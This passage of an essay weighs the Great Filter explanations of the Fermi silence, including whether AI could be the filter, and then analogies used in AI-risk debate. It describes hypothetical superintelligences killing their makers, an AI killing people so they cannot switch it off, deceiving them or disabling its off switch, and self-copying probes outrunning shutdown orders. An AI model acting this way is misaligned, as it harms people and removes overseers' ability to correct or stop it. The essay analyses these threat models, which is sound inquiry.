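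Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years. They accept that this looks like what Carter's model predicts, but offer other explanations.

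An event may look unique because its other occurrences left no trace. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of plants took in a photosynthetic bacterium that became part of its cells. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same around 100 million years ago. There are three known photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* and more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists today would probably not know it had existed.

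The first occurrence of an evolutionary step can also prevent later ones. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to evolve the same ability. Their oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life had first arisen. In such cases, we should expect a step to have occurred only once even if it was easy.

This leaves Carter's question of why people arrived so late, as he had found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed them. Mills and colleagues suggest that the cause was a lack of oxygen. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen level, and the Earth has reliably had this only for roughly the last 400 million years, about 9 per cent of its history. A lack of oxygen also delayed complex cells and animals, although they needed much less of it.

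The paper says that it has not falsified the hard-steps model. Its alternative also assumes, but cannot show, that a planet like Earth will usually build up oxygen in time. If most planets never do, the improbable step would be geological rather than biological, and it would still be an early filter.

Mills and colleagues describe the Great Filter as dependent on the hard-steps model. I think this is wrong. Hanson infers a filter from the silence, and hard steps are one place where it might be. If evolution on Earth-like planets is easy and such planets are common, the silence becomes harder to explain and a late filter becomes more likely. Ellery similarly says that criticism of hard steps doesn't affect the argument about future hurdles. Someone who accepts Mills and colleagues' alternative can avoid the conclusion that a late filter is more likely only by denying that the silence needs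 explaining. Mills and colleagues partly do this when they stress how little anyone has searched.

### Should anyone be surprised by the silence?

Sandberg and colleagues think the silence looks puzzling mainly because of how people use the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven quantities, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life and how long a civilisation remains detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each quantity, as though they were certain of it.

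"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an imaginary example in which the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly picks each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of the runs. A few low values are enough to make civilisations very rare, even though the average is still 100.

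They then did this with the Drake equation itself, using ranges that they thought reflected current knowledge. By far the widest was for the origin of life, where they allowed the rate to vary by a standard deviation of 50 factors of ten. The average number of civilisations came out at 27 million per galaxy, but the median was only 0.32, because a minority of extremely optimistic cases pulled up the average. They then took account of different kinds of evidence:

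| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the waste-heat survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row depends on Hanson's claim that civilisations would expand if they could. Someone who rejects that claim should hold a view closer to those in the other rows, but can still think the galaxy is quite likely empty.

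When evidence shows that a product is smaller than expected, the factor we know least about is most likely the reason. In this model, the silence reduces the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between seven and about 10³⁷, but reduces the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most slightly more than half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" that humanity will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible.

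This removes the need for a late filter but not for an early one, since a universe in which life almost never begins has a Great Filter at the second item on Hanson's list. Sandberg and colleagues disagree with Bostrom about how much the silence should worry us, and they have the stronger case as long as the origin of life remains so poorly understood.

The ranges used in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" are a matter of judgement. Nobody has measured how uncertain people ought to be about the origin of life, and 50 factors of ten is a very wide range. The result is less sensitive to this choice than it may appear, since raising the median rate by a factor of ten billion has little effect. Using only the spread of published guesses still gives a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. But according to the paper,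 its conclusion about the future would change if uncertainty about the past steps fell below seven factors of ten. Finding independent life on Mars would remove much of the uncertainty about how life begins. This would move us towards Bostrom's position, but one discovery might not be enough, because we would still know little about the later steps.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson and three colleagues later used hard steps to ask why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for ten times as long as Earth would have a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. The team calculates that more than 99 per cent would appear after today,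 unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains our early arrival by supposing that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. Any civilisation that sees no sign of others must then have evolved before grabby civilisations filled the universe.

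The model needs three inputs:

- **The number of hard steps.** The team uses a middle value of six for the power in the formula, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** They assume that today is a typical date for one to start. This doesn't require us to become grabby. They compare it to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without actually jumping.
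- **How fast they expand.** If they were slow, we would probably see their regions in the sky, often looking much larger than the full moon. We see none, so they probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

The speed of expansion matters because a faster civilisation would be visible for less time before it arrived. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible from Earth for a billion years before it got here. At nine tenths, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. From most of the places where we could have seen a civilisation that fast, it would already have reached us, and we would never have evolved.

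With these inputs, the team estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. This changes a premise of Hanson's 1998 essay. Expansion would still be visible to anyone its light had reached, but a nearly half-full universe can look empty from Earth because that light has not yet arrived.

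The puzzle of our early arrival depends on two uncertain claims. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage. And planets around small stars may rarely be habitable, since many of these stars produce violent flares that could strip away an atmosphere. Hanson and colleagues reply that to resolve the puzzle, such planets would have to be nearly useless for life, not just somewhat worse than Earth, which is hard to establish if life can take paths very different from ours.

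The model doesn't require a late filter either. In it, there is about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies, and the past steps can make them that rare. But the model doesn't determine how many civilisations reach our stage and stop there. If *R* is the ratio of these quiet civilisations to grabby ones, our own chance of expanding is about 1 in *R*. With a power of six, *R* would have to exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. It would have to exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active there now, even if each lasted a million years.

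In a Twitter poll run by one of the authors, the median answer put *R* for humanity at about 2.5, or a 40 per cent chance of expanding. Anyone that hopeful should expect the search for signals to find nothing in our galaxy. A signal from a nearby civilisation would suggest that *R* is enormous and that almost no civilisation gets past our stage.

A rule called the self-indication assumption points towards a large *R*. Under this rule, we should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers like us that it implies. A universe where many civilisations reach our stage and almost all of them go no further contains far more such observers than one where hardly any get this far. Someone who accepts the rule therefore has a reason to expect a late filter even without a discovery on Mars. Philosophers disagree about the rule, partly because it also implies that we should be almost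 certain, before making any astronomical observations, that the universe is infinite or at least extremely large.

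## Whether AI could be the Great Filter

AI is an obvious candidate for a late filter, because any civilisation that invents computers might go on to build a superintelligence. But to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations, AI would have to destroy nearly every civilisation that developed it and leave nothing behind that astronomers on Earth could see. Most people who propose AI as the filter have focused on the destruction and said little about what happens to the machines afterwards.

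### Garrett's race between AI and space travel

The astrophysicist Michael Garrett makes the fullest case for AI as the Great Filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. Engineers can improve AI largely through computation, whereas space travel requires enormous energy, better materials and ways to keep people alive in harsh places. Garrett expects every civilisation to face the same gap, so each would develop superintelligence while all its members still lived on one planet.

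He describes two ways this could end. Rival groups might build AI into their weapons before it became superintelligent, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that nobody intended. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance because they need so much space and energy, and kill them with an engineered virus.

Garrett thinks a civilisation spread over several planets would be safer, since the survivors of a disaster on one planet could learn from it. Such a civilisation could also test advanced AI at an isolated outpost. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an article about Garrett's paper, objected that superintelligent machines would reach any colony before the colonists did, because machines can withstand much greater acceleration. A second planet would protect a civilisation well against nuclear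 war, but not much against an enemy that could travel between planets.

To work out what astronomers should expect to find, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*ₜ × *L*

- *N* is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time.
- *R* is the number of stars that form each year.
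- *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- *n*ₑ is the average number of planets suitable for life around each of those stars.
- *f*ₗ is the fraction of suitable planets on which life develops.
- *f*ᵢ is the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence.
- *f*ₜ is the fraction of those that produce a civilisation with radio technology.
- *L* is the number of years for which such a civilisation sends out signals.

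Garrett puts the product of the first three factors at about 0.1 a year, or one new habitable planet every ten years. For the product of the next three he also uses 0.1. He calls this value optimistic and notes that biologists suggest far smaller ones. The equation then becomes

*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01 × *L*

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years after they start using radio, the galaxy contains one or two of them at a time. Garrett concludes that such a filter fits the failure of radio searches so far.

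The silence fits short lifetimes, but it would also fit much longer ones. If civilisations lasted a million years, the formula would give 10,000 of them, and the nearest would probably still be hundreds of light years away. Garrett himself says that a civilisation with broadcasts like ours would be extremely hard to detect even among the nearest stars. The silence also doesn't require short lifetimes if the biologists are right. If the three biological and technical factors had a product of one in ten million, the galaxy would be empty most of the time even if civilisations lasted ten million years.

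The bigger difficulty is explaining what happened to the machines. On Garrett's figures, a new civilisation appears about once a century, so about 50 million have appeared in the last five billion years. Their short lives would explain why hardly any are broadcasting now, but not why none of their machines spread. Garrett says machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and he finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers. Yet he concludes that both perish. A nuclear war might destroy both, but a virus would kill only the makers. Centauri Dreams raises the same problem, pointing out that astronomers ought to be able to detect a machine culture that replaced its makers.

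Garrett's advice is also hard to reconcile with his explanation. He calls for strict worldwide regulation of AI, though he doubts that governments can achieve it. If regulation had saved just one in a million of those earlier civilisations, 50 would have survived, with plenty of time to spread. So AI could be the Great Filter that explains the silence only if precautions almost never work.

### Bailey's hunters

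In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) identifies AI as a possible filter by ruling out other threats. He heads a department at the US National Intelligence University and wrote the essay for people who work in intelligence. He considers natural disasters too rare, citing a study that put the chance of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000 a year. He argues that climate change is slow enough for a civilisation to respond, and that humanity has already survived decades with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have largely controlled. That leaves poorly understood technologies that would be harder to control, and AI is his main example.

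Bailey uses Ngo's second species argument to explain why AI would be so dangerous. He adds that the last time two intelligent species shared the Earth, modern humans interbred with Neanderthals, killed some of them and possibly ate them.

The elimination is weaker than it looks. In the same essay, Bailey warns that people underestimate the kinds of disaster that would have wiped them out, because nobody would be left to record one. This applies to nuclear war too, since any civilisation that can look back on its own Cold War has survived it, no matter how many others did not.

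Bailey also suggests that the filter might be the "competitive AI offspring" of the first species to build such a machine, now moving through space and destroying biological rivals that reveal themselves. This avoids Garrett's difficulty, because the machines survive and a single successful one could silence a whole galaxy. It is also consistent with our being alive, since our oldest radio broadcasts have travelled only about 100 light years and the machines may not have detected them yet.

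But it would be strange for such a machine to wait for broadcasts. For more than two billion years, anyone with a good enough telescope could have detected oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere and suspected life. A machine that wanted no rivals could sterilise a planet of microbes much more easily than it could fight a civilisation. It would also have to patrol the galaxy without doing anything that astronomers could notice. Bailey acknowledges that there is no astronomical evidence that AI is the filter.

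### Why a hostile AI should be visible

Robin Hanson made the main objection to AI as the filter. He argued that people should take seriously the possibility that some disaster lies ahead of them, but that it "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis develops the point in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. A machine that killed its makers and then took over other stars would itself be the kind of expanding life that the filter is supposed to prevent. If this had happened often, we would see such machines, or they would already have reached us and we wouldn't be here.

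A simple calculation shows how strong the objection is. Let *N* now stand for the number of civilisations that ever reached our stage, counting only those near enough and old enough for us to see the results. Let *q* be the chance that any one of them produces a visibly expanding AI. If their fates are independent, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ

| Chance *q* | 10 civilisations | 100 civilisations | 1,000 civilisations |
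|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If each civilisation has a 10 per cent chance (*q*) of ending the silence, a silent galaxy is unremarkable with ten civilisations but practically impossible with a thousand. For Garrett's 50 million civilisations to have an even chance of leaving the galaxy silent, *q* would have to be about 1 in 70 million.

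Lewis concludes that the more someone believes in a late filter, the less they should believe in expanding hostile AI, and vice versa. Suppose someone thinks the filter is equally likely to be early, in which case no other civilisation has reached our stage, or late, in which case 1,000 have. Independently, she thinks it equally likely that a tenth of civilisations at our stage produce an expanding AI or that none do. Each of the four combinations starts at 25 per cent.

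The silent sky all but rules out a late filter combined with common expanding AI. If something else stops all the remaining civilisations under a late filter, silence is equally likely under the other three combinations, and the probability of each rises to a third. Her probability that expanding AI is common falls from 50 to 33 per cent. It would fall almost to zero if she became certain that the filter was late, but return to 50 per cent if she became certain that it was early, because a sky with no civilisations in it is not evidence of what AI does to them.

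So the silence offers little reassurance about AI to anyone who already thinks the filter is early. Someone who started at 90 per cent for an early filter would lower her estimate for expanding AI only from 50 to about 47 per cent. Lewis allows for this, writing that intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare, while any civilisation that does arise has only a one in ten chance of getting safely through an intelligence explosion.

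*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. Its author argues that unless humanity is unique, something must limit growth long before machines consume everything they can reach, so unlimited consumption by indifferent machines is unlikely. The author still fears a late filter of some other kind. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that humanity is not unique, but Sandberg and colleagues found that current knowledge leaves a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. In that case, nobody else has ever tried to build these machines.

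The calculation doesn't depend on the AI being hostile, because a friendly superintelligence might also spread between the stars and would be just as visible. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, another LessWrong post, doesn't mention hostility. It argues that if AI could easily colonise the universe, the filter must act before civilisations develop it. People may be close to developing it now, so either the filter is already behind us or AI is much harder than it looks. We can therefore infer from the silence at most that few civilisations have built a superintelligence that spread, not whether one would treat people well.

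A reader of that post suggested a third possibility, that civilisations tend to destroy themselves just before they can build such an AI. Another reader thought this unlikely unless the fatal technology came directly before superintelligence in nearly every civilisation's development, and proposed AI-powered weapons as a candidate. Garrett's accidental nuclear war would also fit, and the visibility objection doesn't apply to it because it happens before there is a superintelligence to spread. But the timing would have to be very consistent across civilisations, which would presumably develop weapons, spacecraft and computers in different orders. A few survivors would be enough to fill the galaxy.

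### Machines that stop when their makers die

AI could still be the filter if the machines don't last. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a slow version in which AI kills nobody and the filter is a falling birth rate. He projects that women will eventually average 1.35 children each, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. In his model, humanity peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, shrinks to 10 million by about 2550 and reaches 10,000 around the year 3000. He expects the same of any species that reaches the top of its food chain, keeps its young alive and learns to control its own reproduction.

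Machines would take over more of the work as people became scarce, but Dougan thinks they would remain tools and would stop once nobody was left to use them. He takes our failure to detect alien civilisations as a sign that machines never become conscious, since we would see conscious machines colonising the galaxy.

This last step is a mistake. We would also see an empty sky if no other species had ever built a machine. And an unconscious system could carry on mining, repairing itself and launching probes if someone had set it up to do so. A shrinking population that relied on its machines would have good reason to make them able to maintain themselves.

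The forecast of extinction is also fragile. Dougan points out that no advanced economy has reversed its falling fertility, but his model assumes that this will remain true for a thousand years. If some families or religious groups keep having many children, and enough of those children do the same, they will make up a growing share of the population. For depopulation to be the Great Filter, this process would have to fail on nearly every planet.

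A faster version needs an AI that is dangerous but not yet self-sufficient. For instance, a system might help someone make a virus before there were robots that could run the power stations. The makers would die, and the computers would lose power soon afterwards. This seems possible and would be a catastrophe, but it would explain the silence only if it happened almost every time. If all 1,000 civilisations in the table built a fatal AI, and each AI had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving and spreading, the chance of silence would still be about 1 in 23,000.

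### Machines that stay at home or spread quietly

An AI might also survive but have no goals involving the rest of the galaxy. A reader of *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* pointed out that AI builders will usually give an AI goals about their own planet. Weapons designers want a weapon that works against a particular enemy, and cautious developers will limit the scope of their prototypes' goals. An AI that went wrong might then wreck its planet and never leave its solar system.

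Someone replied that energy is useful for nearly any goal, so a powerful AI would try to get more of it wherever it could. The first reader asked what goal confined to one solar system could need energy from another. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star, and the AI would already have all the energy from its own sun.

I think the first reader is right that energy alone is a weak reason to leave. Security is a better reason. An AI that wanted to protect what it had achieved at home might worry about rivals from elsewhere, and could watch for them or reach nearby stars first. Only a small share of these machines would need to reason this way.

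The disagreement also matters for the case that AI is dangerous. A common argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people to get the energy and materials they depend on. But a machine that would kill for resources would be unlikely to stop at the edge of its solar system. Anyone who proposes that AI is the filter because it would stay in its own solar system therefore needs another reason for it to kill people. For example, a machine with a limited task might kill people so that they couldn't switch it off before it finished.

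Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether AI would make expansion more or less likely. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues that as civilisations become too complicated for their members to run, they will hand more decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in a galactic empire if the main motives for building one were prestige and romance. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev agrees that AI might cancel the prestige projects, but not that it would cancel everything, because what is rational depends on what a civilisation wants. One that wants to preserve its knowledge, or just to survive, has a good reason to keep backups around other stars.

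Ivliev sets out a condition for when backups are worthwhile:

*p* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster that would destroy the civilisation if everything it had were in one place, *V* is the value it puts on surviving, and *c* is the cost of the backups. He estimates that *c* would be tiny. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. There are about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, so one launch a year would cover them all in 10,000 years. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

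The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI, which would also lose everything it cared about if a single disaster destroyed it. The condition leaves out the risk that a distant copy might change over time and come back as a rival. An AI that wanted sole control might therefore prefer not to create any. Ivliev expects civilisations to limit how far their probes copy themselves and to keep the power to shut them down. But a shutdown order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light years away.

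Ivliev thinks these outposts would be small and hard to detect, but he doesn't rely on this to explain why we have found none. He argues that if there had been enough old civilisations, they would have left at least a few probes in our solar system, so probably none within range of us ever reached the necessary stage. He defines this stage as having industry in space that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from its makers, and he guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. He allows that AI could be what destroys civilisations before they get there. But searches for small objects on the Moon or among the asteroids have barely begun, so the absence of probes is still an assumption.

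Other machines might hide because they fear each other. Some readers of Centauri Dreams brought up the "dark forest", science fiction's name for a galaxy in which everyone keeps quiet to avoid being attacked. One of them doubted that this could work, because a civilisation would have to hide everything it had built from every kind of telescope and from probes sent to watch living planets. An AI that started hiding only after killing its makers could not take back the signals they had already sent.

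### Expansion close to the speed of light

The faster an AI spreads, the less warning it gives. As with the fast-spreading civilisations in the model of Hanson and colleagues, light from a fast AI's first conquests would arrive only shortly before the AI did. If it set out from a billion light years away at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, people on Earth would have about a million years to see it coming, ignoring the expansion of the universe. That is only a ten-thousandth of the age of the galaxy, so we would be unlikely to be living in that period. Machines that started far away could therefore be on their way to us even if we see no sign of them.

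Speed doesn't explain the silence of our own galaxy in the same way. Light crosses the Milky Way in about 100,000 years. Nearly all of Garrett's 50 million civilisations would have risen and fallen much earlier than 100,000 years ago, so any fast-moving AI they produced would have reached us long ago.

Someone who thinks AIs often expand through space can answer that civilisations can arise only where expanding machines haven't yet arrived. We were therefore bound to find our planet untouched, just as we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life had evolved.

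The strength of this answer depends on whether our own survival counts as evidence. Suppose that 100 civilisations would arise in a universe if nobody interfered. In one universe, nobody expands, so all 100 arise and see an empty sky. In another, fast-moving machines take 99 of the planets first, and the one remaining civilisation also sees an empty sky. Someone who asks only what a civilisation like ours would see gets the same answer in both cases, so the silence gives her no reason to favour either universe. But someone who also asks how likely such a civilisation was to exist will favour the universe without expansion, perhaps by as much as 100 to 1.

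The philosopher John Leslie gave an example that supports counting survival as evidence. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, and they all miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

The date at which humanity appeared is less controversial evidence. If expanding AIs were common, most civilisations that escaped them would have arisen early, before the machines had spread. We don't seem to be early. A reader of *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* cited an estimate that Earth-like planets around stars like the Sun are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If civilisations on those planets developed at about our pace and often produced expanding machines, we appeared very late for the galaxy to still be free of them. This suggests that either civilisations or expanding machines are rare.

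### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

In 2010, Katja Grace argued that our existence is a reason to expect a late filter. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us.

Until then, philosophers knew the assumption as a defence against the doomsday argument. In Bailey's example of that argument, everyone who will ever live stands in a line in order of birth, and you are in about the 60 billionth place. Humanity might die out after 100 billion people, or it might spread into space and reach 10¹⁸. If you think of yourself as a random person from the line, you are certain to be among the first 100 billion in the short line but have only a 1 in 10 million chance of it in the long one. So even if you first thought the two futures equally likely, you should now expect humanity to die out early.

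The self-indication assumption cancels this exactly. The long line contains 10 million times as many people, so you should start by giving it 10 million times as much weight. Hanson had accepted the assumption partly for this reason. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) then showed that the assumption leads back to a prediction of doom once you consider other planets.

Hanson explains her example in his post *Very Bad News*. It has three possible worlds, each with three planets. In the first world the filter comes before life, in the second before intelligence, and in the third before the colonisation of space. If one planet in each world passes the filter, the first two worlds each contain one civilisation at our stage, while the third contains three. Three of the five places where we might find ourselves are therefore in the world with the late filter.

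Someone who began by giving each world a probability of one third should therefore raise the third world's probability to three fifths. Two of that world's three civilisations are about to fail, so her chance of belonging to a doomed one is two fifths. Without the self-indication assumption, it would be two ninths.

The effect grows with the number of planets. If each world had a million planets and still only one planet in each got through, the world with the late filter would contain a million civilisations at our stage, while the others would contain one each. Our chance of getting through would be about three in a million. Hanson wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity and was far more eager to see people build better refuges.

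Grace examined how much this depends on the assumption in a thesis later that year, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010). She applied three popular principles for reasoning about one's own place in the world. Two of them reliably implied that people had underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as though they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, gave different results for some inputs to her model. She concluded that people confident that one of the main principles was correct should expect extinction more than they had.

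*SIA won't doom you*, by an early critic who had at first seen no flaw in the argument, objects that we know roughly how old the galaxy is and that every argument about the filter depends on time. Silence means little unless civilisations have had time to expand, and it means a great deal if many have had billions of years. Grace's example of three planets includes no dates, so it shows the direction of the assumption's effect but not how strong that effect would be in the real galaxy.

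The assumption makes a late filter more likely and an expanding AI less likely. An AI that spreads takes over planets where civilisations might otherwise have arisen, which leaves fewer observers like us. Someone who accepts Grace's argument should therefore worry most about disasters that do not spread to neighbouring stars, such as an accidental nuclear war or an AI that does not outlast its makers.

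Carl Shulman and Bostrom have pointed out that the self-indication assumption also favours the view that we are living in a computer simulation. A civilisation that filled a galaxy could simulate far more people with experiences like ours than would ever live in a galaxy full of short-lived civilisations. If such simulations are possible, the assumption gives most weight to universes in which somebody did get past the filter and we are among the people they simulated. We could then infer little from it about where the filter lies in the world outside the simulation. Anyone who finds it absurd to conclude that we are simulated has a reason to distrust the assumption, and therefore Grace's argument, which depends on it.

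## What the comparisons share, where they differ, and objections to the method

The comparisons with gorillas, anthills and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations carry over different relations and support different conclusions, although writers often cite them together as though they all pointed to the same danger. The conquests need a separate row from the message from space because, unlike the message, they bear on control.

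| Source case | Relation carried over | Conclusion it supports | Most serious disanalogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and people | The more intelligent party decides what happens to the other | Control | People can try to choose an AI system's goals, but apes had no say in what humans would want |
| An anthill and a reservoir | The stronger party needs the space and gives the weaker one's losses too little weight | Harm as a side effect | The engineer learned none of her values from ants, but AI systems learn from human writing |
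| People who don't trade with ants | A party with nothing to offer gets no bargain | None directly, though it removes one reason for restraint | People can talk to AI systems, but not to ants |
| Ants beside a motorway | The stronger party has no interest in the weaker one | Not noticing | An AI system that people can switch off has a reason to watch them |
| Aliens who announce their arrival | A more capable party with unknown aims is coming | None of the four, only that people should prepare | The aliens are coming anyway, but AI arrives only if people build it |
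| Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque | A small force gains power by exploiting divisions | Control | The two sides were equally intelligent |
| The silent sky | Whatever stopped other civilisations may stop ours | Destruction, though not necessarily by a stronger mind | There may never have been any other civilisations |

In every row but the last, the weaker party, such as gorillas or the Aztecs, had no part in making the stronger one. Developers do make AI systems, so these six comparisons share a weakness, and together they add less support than six independent cases would. People who are confident that developers can choose a machine's goals have a reason to discount all six, and those who expect developers to fail already have a reason to worry without the comparisons.

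### Comparisons that contradict one another

A machine that ignored people, as Kaku's road builders ignore the ants, wouldn't deceive them or disable the off switch, but one that saw people as a threat would study them closely, as the simulated humans in Yudkowsky's story study their captors. Either machine might harm people as a side effect, but one machine can't both overlook people and set out to destroy them.

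Giving one of the two predictions a higher probability therefore leaves less for the other. If someone raises her estimate that a superintelligence would ignore people and leave them unharmed from 20 to 50 per cent, the combined probability of all other outcomes falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The comparisons with the conquests and with ants conflict in a similar way. The Spaniards wanted labour, so they had a reason to keep people alive, but hardly anyone wants anything from ants.

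The Great Filter is mainly an inference from the observation that we see no alien civilisations. New observations can therefore change it, as the discovery of life that arose independently on Mars would. The argument relies on other civilisations being like ours only at its last step, the inference that whatever stopped them would stop us too. The filter is also hard to reconcile with the anthill comparison, because a machine that took whatever resources it could use would probably be visible to astronomers.

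### Barnett's objection to analogies

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in 2024 that people who discuss the risks of AI should rely on analogies much less. He collected ten examples, including Russell's remark that building such machines is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. Barnett accepted that an analogy can help explain an idea, but he objected that analogies lead people to think they know how future AI systems will behave when nobody has given them a model of how those systems work.

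Barnett also thought that people choose their analogies to fit a conclusion. On a podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between training an AI system and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. People raise dogs at home too, but that comparison leads to the opposite expectation. The chimpanzee comparison illustrates how misalignment is possible, since a well-treated animal can still turn out dangerous. To show that misalignment is likely, someone would have to explain why AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

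Barnett would accept comparisons as evidence for a probability if someone first searched for all the relevant cases, whichever conclusion they supported. By that standard, gorillas would be one case among many, alongside dogs, cattle, rats and mosquitoes, and Kokotajlo would have to include failed expeditions.

Sceptics about the danger also choose convenient comparisons. The well-known term *stochastic parrot* describes a language model as stitching words together without regard to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) accepts that developers train these models to reproduce patterns in text, but argues that most people who have used ChatGPT can see it does much more than parrot.

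Many of Barnett's readers disagreed with him. He had pictured a future in which AI systems grow up inside human society, speak its languages and befriend hundreds of millions of people. One reader objected that this implicitly compares AI with children, and that an explicit analogy would be easier to challenge. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. Another reader noted that he called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends without explaining why trends should be a better guide than comparisons with other kinds of mind.

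A stronger reply was that the chimpanzee is useful as a counterexample. One chimpanzee that grows up in a loving home and attacks someone is enough to show that good treatment does not always produce good behaviour, even if many golden retrievers raised the same way are gentle. Many people rely on that rule when they assume that an AI system will turn out well if its developers treat it as good parents treat a child. Barnett could accept this reply, since he objected only to using the chimpanzee to forecast how AI will behave.

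Other readers thought it pointless to argue about which animal is the right comparison, because future AI will resemble aliens in some ways and domestic animals in others. One suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible competing one and explain where AI falls between the two.

### A mother and her baby

As an alternative, Hinton has compared AI to a tiger cub, which people should worry about unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed a mother and her baby as a better model. He said he knew of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

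"Controls" is an exaggeration. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or what it eats. The baby's fate depends on its mother at least as much as a gorilla's depends on a ranger. The baby comparison therefore supports the same conclusion about control as the gorilla comparison, but differs in what the stronger party wants.

For this to carry over to AI, a system would have to care about people more than about its other goals, and want to keep caring about them. Hinton discussed the second requirement at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026. According to Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, he argued that a mother may long for sleep when her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct to get up, because she knows the baby would suffer. A caring machine that could rewrite its own code might keep its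 concern for people for the same reason.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are closely tied to chemistry and physiology, and TechCentral.ie endorses his criticism. This shows that developers can't simply copy what happens in mothers, but something else might still produce the same concern in a machine.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to produce concern for others in small neural networks. In one simulated world, a few people get thirsty and ask for water. The network can bring it, replace water that is poisoned, or earn a reward by carrying on with its own task. Balogh proves that if neither the network's inputs nor its objective depends on what happens to the people, the network learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes the researcher labels harmful. Concern for others therefore has to come from outside the network's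 own reward.

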